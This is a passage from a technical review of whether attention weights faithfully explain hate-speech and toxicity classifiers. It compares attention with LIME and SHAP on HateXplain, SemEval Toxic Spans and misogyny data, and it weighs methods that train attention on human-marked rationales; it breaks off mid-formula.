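Attention and LIME match the marked words about equally well. They also score similarly on a measure that uses the full ranking of tokens instead of the top five (0.643 against 0.650 for the recurrent network and 0.778 against 0.747 for BERT). Both do better than highlighting five random tokens, which would give a token F1 of roughly 0.22 in a post of average length.

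But even with BERT's attention, about half of the tokens a moderator would see highlighted are ones that nobody marked. BERT also has a higher token F1 than the recurrent network but a lower IoU F1, probably because it picks out more of the right words but leaves gaps in the phrases, as the highlights on "stupid" and "clown" do in the example.

Mathew and colleagues conclude that LIME seems more faithful than attention. The sufficiency scores support this for both classifiers, but attention scores slightly better than LIME on comprehensiveness for BERT. LIME also has an advantage in these tests, because it chooses words by deleting words and measuring how the output changes, which is much the same way the tests score it. Attention's closeness to LIME despite this advantage counts in its favour. Mathew and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so a difference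 of 0.011 may be due to chance. They also give no scores for deleting random words, so it is hard to tell whether 0.278 is a large effect.

Researchers still use these figures as a baseline. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) compare them with those for attention they trained on the marked words.

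### Finding toxic spans

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes Toxic Spans, a 2021 contest that tested whether programs could find the abusive part of a comment. The organisers asked crowd workers to highlight the words that made comments toxic, using comments from the Civil Comments dataset that people had already judged toxic. Teams could train on 7,939 of these comments or use the explanations of a classifier trained only on labels for whole comments. The score was character-level F1, averaged over the 2,000 test comments. If the crowd workers had highlighted nothing in a comment, a program scored 1 for highlighting nothing and 0 for highlighting anything.

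The best team scored 0.708, and random highlighting scored 0.122. A list of words often marked in the training comments scored 0.650, because most marked spans are single words, often "stupid" or "idiot". Finding such words takes little understanding of the sentence, so this is an easy test for attention.

Rusert (2021), in *NLP UIOWA at Semeval-2021 Task 5*, trained a bidirectional LSTM with attention and highlighted every word whose weight was above the average for its comment. When compared with the words people had marked, the highlighted words scored 0.501 after training on the contest's comments plus harmless ones, and the same after training on OLID. The score was 0.352 with Founta's tweets, 0.228 with Davidson's and 0.174 with hateful posts from Gab. The network and the rule for choosing words stayed the same, so how well attention matches people's marks depends heavily on the training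 data.

Rusert also deleted words one at a time, always removing the one that most reduced the predicted probability of toxicity, until the label changed. The deleted words matched the marked ones better than attention did with three of the six training sets and worse with the other three. On the contest's own comments they scored only 0.383, so the words that changed the classifier's decision were often not the ones people would mark.

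Errors in converting words back to character positions partly caused the low scores. They appeared in 75 of a sample of 100 comments with missed words. In one comment, the program found "dumb" but highlighted "thin", from the next word, "things". In 25 of the 100, a stronger insult overshadowed a weaker one, as when the program highlighted "stupid" and "fool" but missed "poser". These errors come from a version that highlighted only words chosen by both attention and deletion, so attention may not have caused all of them. But overshadowing would be expected with attention weights, because they must sum to 1 and any weight "stupid" gains has to come from other words.

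Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021), in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, did better with a different design. They put an attention layer on top of BERT and trained it on 289,298 comments, each labelled as a whole. It scored 0.609, compared with 0.418 for a general list of hate words combined with a list of negative words. They kept BERT unchanged during training because further training made the highlights worse, possibly because it lets BERT move evidence of abuse away from the words that carry it.

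The attention layer found 78% of the single-word spans but only 16% of the longer ones in full. Salemi and colleagues attribute this to attention concentrating on one word and leaving little weight for the others. This is a serious limitation for detecting targeted abuse, which usually involves at least a hostile expression and a reference to someone.

They also report a score of 0.808 when they gave the program each comment's true label, which they take to mean that a better classifier would produce better highlights. But people had judged every comment in the contest toxic, so the "true label" presumably indicates whether the annotators had marked any words. A program given that label could score 1 on every unmarked comment without locating anything.

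### A better classifier with worse highlights

Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) compared attention with programs trained on the marked words themselves in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*. Their dataset has about 11,000 comments, including those from the contest. The LSTM uses the kind of attention that the 2017 papers on comment moderation introduced. For BERT, they averaged the attention weights over the heads of the last layer. For both, they used comments with marked words to tune the threshold for highlighting a word, so the attention-based programs had a little help from the marked words. The table shows F1 averaged over five random splits of the data.

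| Method | Trained on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, labelling each word | Marked words | 0.630 |
| BERT, labelling each word | Marked words | 0.597 |
| LSTM, labelling each word | Marked words | 0.589 |
| LSTM, attention | Labels for whole comments | 0.577 |
| BERT, attention | Labels for whole comments | 0.491 |
| List of words marked in training | Marked words | 0.410 |
| Random | – | 0.073 |

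Surprisingly, the LSTM's attention found the marked words almost as well as an LSTM trained to find them. With 80,000 more training comments, its score rose to 0.588. This would be useful to a platform that has records of many moderation decisions but no highlighted words.

However, the scoring rule makes these results look better than they are. About 5,000 of the 11,000 comments have no marked words, either because the annotators disagreed or because the abuse was only implied. A program that never highlighted anything would therefore score about 0.45. BERT's attention scores only slightly higher than that, and the word list scores lower. The LSTM's lead of about 12 points is more convincing, but some of its score must come from comments where it correctly highlighted nothing.

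BERT classified comments much better than the LSTM, with an AUC of 0.961 against 0.909, but its attention was worse at locating the abuse. A platform that replaced its LSTM with BERT could therefore get better decisions but less useful attention-based highlights. BERT's attention probably locates abuse less well because, by the last layer, each token's vector contains information from the whole comment, so the CLS token can get the information used for classification from many positions.

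People also don't agree perfectly on where the abuse is. When five annotators marked 87 comments, the average agreement between pairs (Cohen's kappa, on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa) was 0.48, rising to 0.65 on the 31 comments that all five considered toxic. The choice of dataset also matters. A list of the words people had marked in HateXplain scored only 0.106 on these comments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute this to toxicity being broader than hate speech.

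### Finding the person or group attacked

Contest entrants only had to find toxic words, and Mathew and colleagues used HateXplain's target groups to measure bias, not to check the weights. In *MUTED*, Tillmann, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether attention falls on the target. Their program displays both the offensive phrase and its target, using a transformer that classifies whole texts and was not trained to find either.

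Muted scores each token by the attention it receives from the CLS token, averaged over all heads of the last layer. A word split into several tokens gets the highest of their scores. Muted highlights the words that score above a threshold. For English, a grammar parser then labels a highlighted subject as the target and a highlighted object as the offensive phrase. These labels will sometimes be wrong, since the target in "I hate those clowns" is the object.

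Tillmann and colleagues tested the attention weights on 475 offensive English tweets and 255 German tweets. People had marked phrases and targets in the English tweets, 342 of which had a target, and the researchers annotated the German tweets themselves. Their classifier is a small four-layer transformer trained on 1.7 million sentences in six languages. They compared it with several others, including HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive Reddit comments. The table shows character-level F1 scores.

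| Classifier | Language | Phrase and target | Phrase only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | English | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| HateBERT, trained on OffensEval data | English | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Tillmann and colleagues' classifier | English | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Random | German | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Tillmann and colleagues' classifier | German | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Attention located targets better than chance but considerably less well than it located offensive phrases. HateBERT's slight lead on targets may not be fair, because the target dataset draws partly on OLID, the same tweets OffensEval used. Two other versions of HateBERT, trained on different datasets, scored 0.24 and 0.27 on targets.

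The target scores are also hard to interpret because one set of weights has to cover both the abusive phrase and the target. Suppose the tweet is "Liberals are pathetic" and attention highlights exactly "Liberals" and "pathetic", which have eight letters each. This would be ideal for a moderator, but only half of the highlighted characters belong to the target, so the target score would be 0.67. A low score can therefore mean either that attention missed the target or that it highlighted the insult as well.

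The examples give some reason to doubt that attention identifies the person attacked. Tillmann and colleagues report that Muted works very well when the target's description is itself derogatory, as in "clowns" or "idiots". There, attention may be responding to the insult and finding the target only because they are the same word. They don't report separate scores for the harder case, a neutral name or pronoun beside a hostile phrase. They found no clear pattern in the tweets with poor target scores, except that Muted missed misspelled targets such as "yal".

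Tillmann and colleagues suggest that the attention weights of the offensive words might locate the target better than those of the CLS token, but they leave this for future work. The idea is sensible because the CLS token gathers information for a decision about the whole tweet, which may not require knowing who the target is. The token "pathetic" has its own set of weights over the other tokens, and these might favour "Liberals" because the meaning of an adjective depends on what it describes. A recurrent classifier with attention pooling could not use this idea, since it has only one set of weights for the whole tweet.

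### Explaining misogyny classifiers

A classifier may not use the target of an abusive word, even if a moderator wants to see it highlighted. *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tweet that aims an obscene word for female anatomy at a boy. Its correct label is "not misogynous", but BERT gave misogyny a probability of 0.78. Deleting part of the obscene word lowered this by 0.356, while deleting "boy" raised it by only 0.008. Because "boy" barely affected the prediction, a heat map that highlighted it would have been plausible but unfaithful.

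This paper is separate from the group's work on spreading attention but uses the same English and Italian misogyny data. It compares attention with four other methods: gradient importance, integrated gradients, SHAP, and sampling and occlusion. SHAP estimates a word's average effect on the output over many combinations of the other words. Sampling and occlusion repeatedly removes a word while varying its neighbours, then averages the changes in the output.

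The table shows the scores for the sentence "You are a smart woman", which BERT wrongly classified as misogynous. A positive score means the word pushed the decision towards misogyny, except in the gradient importance scores, which here show only the size of the effect.

| Word | Change in probability if deleted | Gradient importance | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Sampling and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
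| You | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | 0.008 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Both SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion point clearly to "woman", as the deletion did. Gradient importance ranks "woman" first, but only just ahead of "smart", and integrated gradients gives it a negative score. A developer who saw the last two columns would know at once that the classifier had learned a false clue.

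The attention weights for this sentence varied between layers and heads. In one head of layer 3, most of the weight went to "a". Another head of the same layer did not show this pattern, and in layer 10 the weight gathered around "smart" and "woman". Attanasio and colleagues conclude that attention is neither plausible nor faithful and advise against using it to explain such classifiers.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They printed four of BERT's 144 sets of weights for this sentence and report similar problems with other examples, but they give no score over the whole dataset. They judged whether an explanation was plausible by their own expectations. Disagreement between heads shows that a developer needs a rule for choosing among them, but it doesn't show that every rule fails. Mathew and colleagues used a fixed rule on many posts, and BERT's attention did about as well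 as LIME. Still, the advice is reasonable, because SHAP and sampling-and-occlusion each give one score per word, so the developer doesn't have to choose a head.

### What deletion tests can miss

Attanasio and colleagues' examples also show how deletion tests can mislead. BERT correctly labelled one tweet, which contains three obscene words, as misogynous with a probability of 0.90. Deleting the last of these words lowered the probability by 0.134, while deleting either of the other two changed it by less than 0.01. SHAP had given a high score to one of those two, and sampling and occlusion had given high scores to both. Attanasio and colleagues count these scores as unfaithful. But BERT may well have responded to all three words, and deleting either of the first two may have changed little because the last was enough by itself.

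SHAP can handle the earlier example of a post with two insults, either of which is enough for the classifier to label it abusive. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of abuse of 0.9 with either insult or both, and 0.1 with neither. Deleting one insult leaves the probability at 0.9, but SHAP would give each insult a score of 0.4, the average of the 0.8 it adds when the other is absent and the 0 it adds when the other is present.

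Deleting a group of words solves this problem only if the group includes both insults. If attention highlights just one, comprehensiveness is 0, as it is for a harmless word. Sufficiency distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 for the insult (the best result here) and 0.8 for the harmless word. On HateXplain, the recurrent network's attention had excellent sufficiency (0.001) but the lowest comprehensiveness in the table. Posts with several sufficient cues would produce this pattern, but test-set averages can't establish that they did.

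Deleting a word can also change what a sentence means. One of the Italian examples begins with a common two-word oath, literally "pig whore", followed by a vulgar comment about a woman. BERT gave the sentence a 0.03 probability of being misogynous. Deleting the first word of the oath raised the probability by 0.947, and deleting the second raised it by 0.797. These changes add up to 1.74, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so they can't be separate contributions of the two words. Removing "pig" leaves a word that reads as an insult to a woman.

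The problem is worse when a test removes many words. The sufficiency test on HateXplain gives the classifier five words from a post of about 23, although it was trained only on complete posts. The recurrent network was more confident with the five words LIME selected than with the full post, so its sufficiency score is negative. Eilertsen and colleagues interpret negative scores as a sign that the rest of the post distracts the classifier. The scores could also be negative because a string of five slurs, unlike anything in the training data, produces an extreme output.

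A researcher could include randomly shortened posts in the training data, so that the classifier is also trained on broken grammar, but the test would then apply to a slightly different classifier. Comparing the results with those of random deletions is easier and doesn't change the classifier. If deleting the words with high attention weights has a much larger effect than deleting random words, broken grammar is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

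## What training attention on human-marked words achieves

People can mark the words in a post that justify its label. A classifier trained only on labels for whole posts gives much of its attention to unmarked words, but researchers can train its attention weights on the marks too. The finished classifier then needs no marks to classify a new post. In *Sequence Classification with Human Attention*, Barrett et al. (2018) tried a related approach with recurrent networks, estimating human attention from eye-tracking data instead of asking people to mark words. They reported substantial improvements on several tasks, including abusive-language detection.

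Training attention on human-marked words should make the weights more plausible, since they are trained to match the words people marked. Its effect on the classifier's accuracy and the weights' faithfulness is harder to predict. A network could learn to put its attention on the marked words and still base its decision on something else.

### A second term in the loss

Training adjusts a network to minimise a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Attention supervision adds a second term:

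total loss = classification loss + λ · attention loss

The attention loss measures how far the attention weights are from a target built from people's marks, and λ controls how much this counts.

Mathew and colleagues built the attention targets for HateXplain by giving each token a 1 for each annotator who marked it and a 0 for each who didn't, averaging these values and applying softmax. If all three annotators marked "stupid" in "you stupid clown" and two marked "clown", the averages are 0, 1 and 0.67, which softmax turns into 0.18, 0.48 and 0.34. That leaves a lot of weight on "you", which nobody marked, so they divide the averages by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.2 would give 0.01, 0.84 and 0.16. For harmless posts, the target is uniform attention.

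Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) point out in *Why Is It Hate Speech?* that when abuse is only implied, annotators tend to mark most of the sentence, so the attention target is almost uniform and looks like the target for a harmless post.

Eilertsen and colleagues, who call their method Supervised Rational Attention, apply the attention loss only to offensive and hateful posts. A token counts as marked if at least half of the annotators marked it, and the loss is

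attention loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

where n is the number of tokens, aᵢ is the attention that the CLS token pays to token i, and rᵢ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other. With the weights from the earlier worked example (0.090, 0.665 and 0.245) and both "stupid" and "clown" marked, the loss is (0.008 + 0.112 + 0.570)/3, or 0.230. It can't reach zero, because the weights sum to 1 while each marked word has a target of 1. The minimum is 0.167, with a weight of 0.5 on each marked word. The loss therefore rewards attention that covers a whole abusive phrase, which unsupervised attention often fails to do.

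Gong and colleagues had labels for sentences, not words, so their target spreads the weight evenly over every word of the abusive sentences in a YouTube comment. They tried three attention losses. Two of them use the absolute and the squared differences between weights and target. The third, the encoded loss, first passes both through small trained layers:

attention loss = −tanh(W₁g + b₁) · tanh(W₂a + b₂)

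where g is the target and a the attention weights. They introduced these layers because the target is flat within an abusive sentence while real attention weights vary from word to word. But the formula has a loophole. Training can make b₁ and b₂ so large that every entry of both vectors is close to 1, which minimises the loss whatever the attention weights are.

### Effects on classification

Gong and colleagues tested the three losses on a bidirectional LSTM with the attention mechanism of Yang and colleagues. The table gives averages over five random splits of the data. The middle column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative than AUC when abusive comments are the minority.

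| Training | AUC | Precision–recall area | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment labels | 0.796 | 0.585 | 0.584 |
| Comment and sentence labels | 0.803 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| The same, with squared attention loss | 0.810 | 0.636 | 0.608 |
| The same, with absolute attention loss | 0.814 | 0.638 | 0.618 |
| The same, with encoded attention loss | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.624 |

The second row is a good control because that network had the same sentence labels but used them as extra training examples. The network trained with the encoded loss scores 4.0 points of F1 higher than the first row, but 3.1 of those points come from the extra labels. Its gains over the second row, 0.9 points of F1 and 2.3 points of AUC, are statistically significant. The two simpler losses helped less, and one slightly lowered F1. Because of the loophole, some of the encoded loss's advantage may have little to do with where attention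 falls.

The gains were larger when the network had to identify which kind of group-directed abuse a comment contained. Gong and colleagues sorted 1,979 abusive comments into four categories and trained one network on all of them. The encoded loss raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.608 to 0.643 for gender and sexuality, from 0.505 to 0.551 for race and nationality, from 0.760 to 0.788 for appearance, and from 0.508 to 0.610 for ideology and religion. For race and nationality, training on the four categories together helped more than the encoded loss did, since a separate network with the same attention loss reached 0.354.

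On HateXplain, the improvements in classification are small. Mathew and colleagues report that supervising attention raised macro F1 from 0.614 to 0.629 for a recurrent network and from 0.674 to 0.687 for BERT. Eilertsen and colleagues tested ten strengths of supervision on BERT. Macro F1 was between 0.669 and 0.694, with no steady trend, compared with 0.671 without supervision. At the strength they chose (λ = 10), the standard deviation over five runs was 0.010, so the true gain may be 0.01 or zero.

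Kim and colleagues used the marks without an attention loss. In their method, masked rationale prediction, BERT received each token with a vector showing whether annotators had marked it. They hid half of these marks and trained BERT to predict them from the text and the remaining marks. They then trained the same network to classify posts, with all the marks hidden. In the first stage, they trained a control model to predict hidden words instead, so it had extra training on the same posts but without the marks. Macro F1 was 69.9 (out of 100) with the marks and 67.5 for the control, but accuracy was only 0.4 points higher with the marks.

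*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised attention with maximum pooling on 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, half of them offensive. Experts had marked the words that expressed a moral judgement, such as an accusation of betrayal. A bidirectional recurrent network with supervised attention had a macro F1 of 0.801. The same kind of network with maximum pooling scored 0.811, and a simple model that ignores word order scored 0.816. These gaps are small, about ten of the 700 test comments at most, but supervised attention had no visible advantage over methods that don't need marked words.

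### False alarms about groups

Annotators often mark the name of a group as part of the reason for a label. Training on their marks could therefore make a classifier more likely to flag any text that mentions that group, or it could teach it which surrounding words matter.

Mathew and colleagues measure this with three AUC scores. The first compares abusive and harmless posts that mention a group. The second compares harmless posts about the group with abusive posts about others, and is low if the classifier raises false alarms about the group. The third compares abusive posts about the group with harmless posts about others, and is low if the classifier misses abuse of the group. Each score combines the results for ten groups, giving the most weight to the worst.

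| BERT classifier | Both mention the group | False alarms | Missed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| Supervised attention in the last layer | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Control that predicts hidden words | 0.790 | 0.677 | 0.809 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| Supervised Rational Attention, λ = 0 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| Supervised Rational Attention, λ = 10 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

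Eilertsen and colleagues compare the last row with Mathew and colleagues' plain BERT and conclude that supervision improves some aspects of fairness and worsens others. But their own run without supervision scored almost the same as the run with it, so the differences from plain BERT must come mainly from something else, such as the training settings or how the data was split.

Masked rationale prediction has the best evidence of a benefit. It beat its control on all three scores, including by 7.1 points on false alarms. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the network learning from the surrounding words whether a word is abusive. That seems plausible, since the method trains the network to predict a mark from its context, whereas an attention loss only trains it where to place attention.

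### Agreement with the marked words

The next table shows how well the attention weights match the words people marked in HateXplain, and how they score on deletion tests. The ranking score uses the order of all the tokens, so it doesn't depend on how many the researchers choose to highlight. Higher scores are better except for sufficiency.

| Classifier | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Ranking score | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
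|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, plain | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, supervised | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, plain | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, supervised in the last layer | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, masked rationale prediction | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| BERT, Supervised Rational Attention | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

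The first four rows come from Mathew and colleagues. Supervision improved the recurrent network's agreement with annotators on every measure but worsened BERT's, which is odd because the method trains attention on the annotators' marks. This may be partly because Mathew and colleagues chose λ for the best classification rather than the best agreement. Harmless posts, about 40% of the data, had flat attention targets, which may also have pulled BERT's attention away from individual words, but the recurrent network improved with the same targets.

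Eilertsen and colleagues supervised one of BERT's 144 attention heads, head 7 in layer 8, and used its weights as the explanation. Its IoU F1 of 0.539 is about four times that of plain BERT. However, they used published scores for plain BERT instead of retraining it, while their own scores are averages of five runs on a new split of the data.

Their run without supervision gives a fairer comparison for that head. Supervision raised its token F1 from 0.122 to 0.648 and the correlation between its weights and the human marks from −0.08 to 0.62. The training clearly worked, although nobody would have chosen this head as an explanation beforehand.

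The fourfold gap in IoU F1 over plain BERT is probably exaggerated, since the ranking score is slightly lower than plain BERT's. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained masked rationale prediction with different targets and report an IoU F1 of up to 0.498, compared with the published 0.141. The same model's token F1 was only 0.552, compared with 0.504. The much larger increase in IoU F1 suggests that the newer papers calculate it differently, which is another reason to doubt the size of the gap.

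They may compare all the highlighted words in a post at once, instead of comparing each stretch separately. In the earlier example, "stupid" and "clown" would then match "stupid lying clown", because together they cover two-thirds of it.

Supervision also made almost any head agree with the annotators. When Eilertsen and colleagues trained each of the 12 heads in layer 8 in turn, IoU F1 was always between 0.528 and 0.551. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But it also means that a researcher can produce a plausible heat map in whichever head they choose, so the agreement doesn't show which heads matter to the decision.

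A moderator wouldn't always want attention to agree with annotators. One post tells people to go back to where they came from, then adds that the writer doesn't hate all immigrants. Without attention supervision, the model gave the highest weights to "you", "go" and "back", but with it, "all" and "hate" received 84% of the attention. Eilertsen and colleagues count this as an improvement because annotators had treated those words as decisive, but many moderators would point to the demand to leave as the abusive part.

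For mixed comments, Gong and colleagues checked how often the sentence with the highest average weight was one that people had labelled abusive. The network with the encoded loss did best, followed by the network that used the sentence labels as extra examples, then the one trained only on comment labels. In the "fret" comment, the encoded loss moved the attention to the insult. The test is easier than it sounds, because more than half of the abusive comments do not mix abusive and harmless sentences, and almost any choice in those would presumably count as correct.

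### Why deletion scores do not rise as well

If training on marks made attention more faithful, deleting the highlighted words should affect the output more than before. The table of HateXplain results shows little sign of this. With an attention loss, comprehensiveness went from 0.278 to 0.281 for the recurrent network and from 0.447 to 0.424 for BERT. It was 0.417 for Supervised Rational Attention, but that figure has a standard deviation of 0.019 and comes from a different division of the data, so it is safer to conclude that comprehensiveness did not rise than that it fell. Masked rationale prediction did raise it, to 0.479, but that method doesn't train the attention weights directly.

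LIME is another method for finding influential words in the same networks. Supervision raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's words from 0.436 to 0.500 in BERT and from 0.308 to 0.343 in the recurrent network. The supervised networks therefore depended more on a few words than before, but their attention was worse than LIME at finding them. Mathew and colleagues also report that increasing λ improved classification, agreement with annotators and sufficiency, but lowered comprehensiveness.

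The contrast is sharper in Portuguese, where Eilertsen and colleagues applied their method to BERTimbau, a Brazilian Portuguese version of BERT, and compared the results with published ones for LIME and SHAP on the same architecture.

| Explanation of BERTimbau | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised attention | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.670 | 0.909 |
| SHAP | 0.683 | 0.846 |

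Supervised attention agreed best with people, but deleting the words it highlighted had only about half the effect. This gap is large enough to take seriously, even though deletion tests favour methods such as LIME and SHAP and the three rows come from separately trained networks.

Eilertsen and colleagues interpret their comprehensiveness score on HateXplain as a sign that the classifier uses both the highlighted words and the wider context. This interpretation fits the sufficiency score of −0.013, which means that the highlighted words alone were enough to support the classifier's prediction. If the rest of the post also contained evidence of abuse, deleting the highlighted words would leave some of that evidence in place.

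But the text left after the deletion may include insults as well as context. The supervised head had a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579, so it missed about 40% of the words that annotators had marked, and any insults among them could keep the probability of abuse high. The high precision also suggests that the head highlighted fewer words than the five per post that Mathew and colleagues used, and deleting fewer words usually has less effect. Deleting all the words that annotators marked would show how much the classifier relies on context.

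Another possibility is that the decision partly bypasses the supervised head. BERT's final CLS vector also depends on the other heads in that layer and on all the layers above. An example from Eilertsen and colleagues fits this account. In a friendly sentence containing a reclaimed racial slur, the supervised head gave the slur 99% of its attention, and the classifier correctly labelled the post as normal. They see this as evidence that supervision helps to distinguish attacks from in-group use. However, the head's attention would probably look much the same if the sentence were an attack, so the classifier must have used information from elsewhere to tell the two apart.

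Another example suggests that supervision does affect decisions. One hateful post compares letting refugees into a country with letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Supervision shifted attention to the words of the comparison, including "refugees", and the classifier's probability for hate speech rose from 7% to 39%. The probability for "offensive" was still higher, and two separately trained networks can differ this much on a single post for reasons other than supervision. A more direct test would be to switch off the supervised head and count how many decisions changed.

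Vargas and colleagues trained BERTimbau with and without supervision. With supervision, IoU F1 rose from 0.761 to 0.836 and comprehensiveness fell from 0.173 to 0.153, which is the same pattern again. But their overlap scores are hard to trust. A multilingual version of BERT had an IoU F1 of 0.819 without any supervision, even though it classified only 53% of the comments correctly, barely better than guessing. Its score can't come from having learned what makes language offensive, so it must partly reflect something easier, perhaps comments in which nearly every word is marked.

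Agreement and comprehensiveness are related, however. Among the eight supervised models whose IoU scores seem comparable in Muscato and colleagues' English results, the correlation between IoU F1 and comprehensiveness is about 0.86, mostly because the two models that matched the marks worst also had the lowest comprehensiveness. This makes sense, since the words people mark are often slurs that any classifier would rely on. But the highest comprehensiveness among the eight was 0.428, slightly below plain BERT's 0.447.

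### When annotators mark different words

All of these methods train attention on words that annotators marked, and annotators often disagree about which words to mark. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the marked words in HateXplain and 0.62 for those in the Portuguese dataset. The words marked by two English annotators overlapped by 0.35 on average (the shared words divided by all the words that either marked), which corresponds to a token F1 of at most about 0.52. Supervised Rational Attention scored 0.651 against the majority's marks, so it agreed with the majority better than annotators typically agree with each other. Raising the score further may only make the model better at imitating one way of settling the annotators' disagreements.

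One post calls people who support illegal immigration and refugees "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators considered it hate speech and marked words such as "immigration", "islamic" and "progressives". The third considered it merely offensive and also marked "idiot". A majority vote drops "idiot", the only plain insult in the post, from the training target. The annotators marked different words because they disagreed about what was wrong with the post, so averaging their marks mixes two explanations.

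Muscato and colleagues compared several ways of handling such disagreement. Hard targets contain the words that the majority marked, and union targets contain the words that anyone marked. Soft targets give each word a value based on how many annotators marked it, and are paired with soft labels that record how the annotators' votes split. The comparison also includes a random condition. The table shows results for Supervised Rational Attention on HateXplain. The last column measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the annotators' votes, so lower is better.

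| Target | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Ranking score | Comprehensiveness | Distance from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | 0.180 |
| Union | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | 0.124 |
| Random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.380 | 0.131 |
| Soft, cross-entropy loss | 0.678 | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.332 | 0.118 |
| Soft, KL loss | 0.673 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | 0.120 |

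Soft targets with a loss based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gave the best token F1 and ranking score, while hard targets gave the best macro F1. The choice of loss mattered at least as much as the choice of target, since the two soft-target versions, which used different losses, differed by 16 points of IoU F1.

The union and random versions used ordinary majority labels, yet they came almost as close to the annotators' votes as training on soft labels did. Soft labels therefore can't explain most of the improvement over the hard version, although the last column seems to support Muscato and colleagues' conclusion that softer targets capture human variation better.

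The random condition has the highest IoU F1 of all. The paper defines it only as "tokens randomly sampled", and its appendix doesn't specify which tokens the sample came from or how many it included. If the sample came from the words that annotators had marked, the targets were an incomplete version of the human marks, and a high overlap would be expected. If it came from the whole post, the score would imply that training attention on random words works as well as training it on human marks, which would cast serious doubt on the measure.

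Other results give no reason to prefer random targets. Their ranking score was the lowest in the table, and their IoU F1 on the Portuguese data was 0.373, compared with 0.716 for hard targets.

The comparison also relies on very few training runs. Muscato and colleagues used one fixed random seed, and most of the scores in the hard row match the five-run averages that Eilertsen and colleagues published. Across those five runs, the standard deviations in English were 0.010 for macro F1 and 0.019 for comprehensiveness, and the standard deviation in Portuguese was 0.114 for comprehensiveness. Several of the differences between targets are no larger than these standard deviations. Muscato and colleagues also report that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are negatively correlated. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so this correlation means that the two tend to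 improve together, although the paper describes it as a trade-off.

Researchers can also misjudge how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes. Eilertsen and colleagues reviewed 597 test posts on which their classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label and judged 335 of the labels questionable. Excluding those posts raised macro F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. Some of the labels may well be wrong, but removing only posts that counted as classifier errors is bound to raise the score. A fair review would also have covered posts on which the classifier and the label agreed.

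Asking people to rate the finished explanations doesn't avoid the problem. Muscato and colleagues showed five people 40 posts in which the model trained on soft targets with cross-entropy loss had highlighted words. The raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue people can't judge by looking, and their agreement was low. One post said mockingly that girls in the Boy Scouts can now bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model highlighted "bring", "real" and "women" but not "sandwiches", and the plausibility scores ranged from 1 to 4.

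## Whether the findings hold for transformers and large language models

Most of the evidence on whether attention explains decisions comes from recurrent classifiers, which give each word one attention weight. Transformers have many attention heads, each with its own weights. BERT's base version has 144 heads, and the large language model Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128.

Even a well-chosen head gives an incomplete account, because information also travels outside attention. Each layer adds the output of its heads to a token's existing vector through a residual connection, so information about the token can pass from the bottom layer to the top without appearing in any attention weight. Hidden states also mix information from different words, as they do in recurrent networks. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer and found that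 in their examples the weights were almost uniform above the third layer, which they attribute to this mixing.

Most large language models are decoders, which generate text from left to right, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. To classify a post, a decoder reads a prompt containing the post and generates a word such as "abusive". The last token of the prompt has attention weights over the post's tokens, but by the upper layers those tokens' representations already contain information from earlier tokens.

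### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that a weight is only half of what a token contributes, even within one head. The head's output for token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

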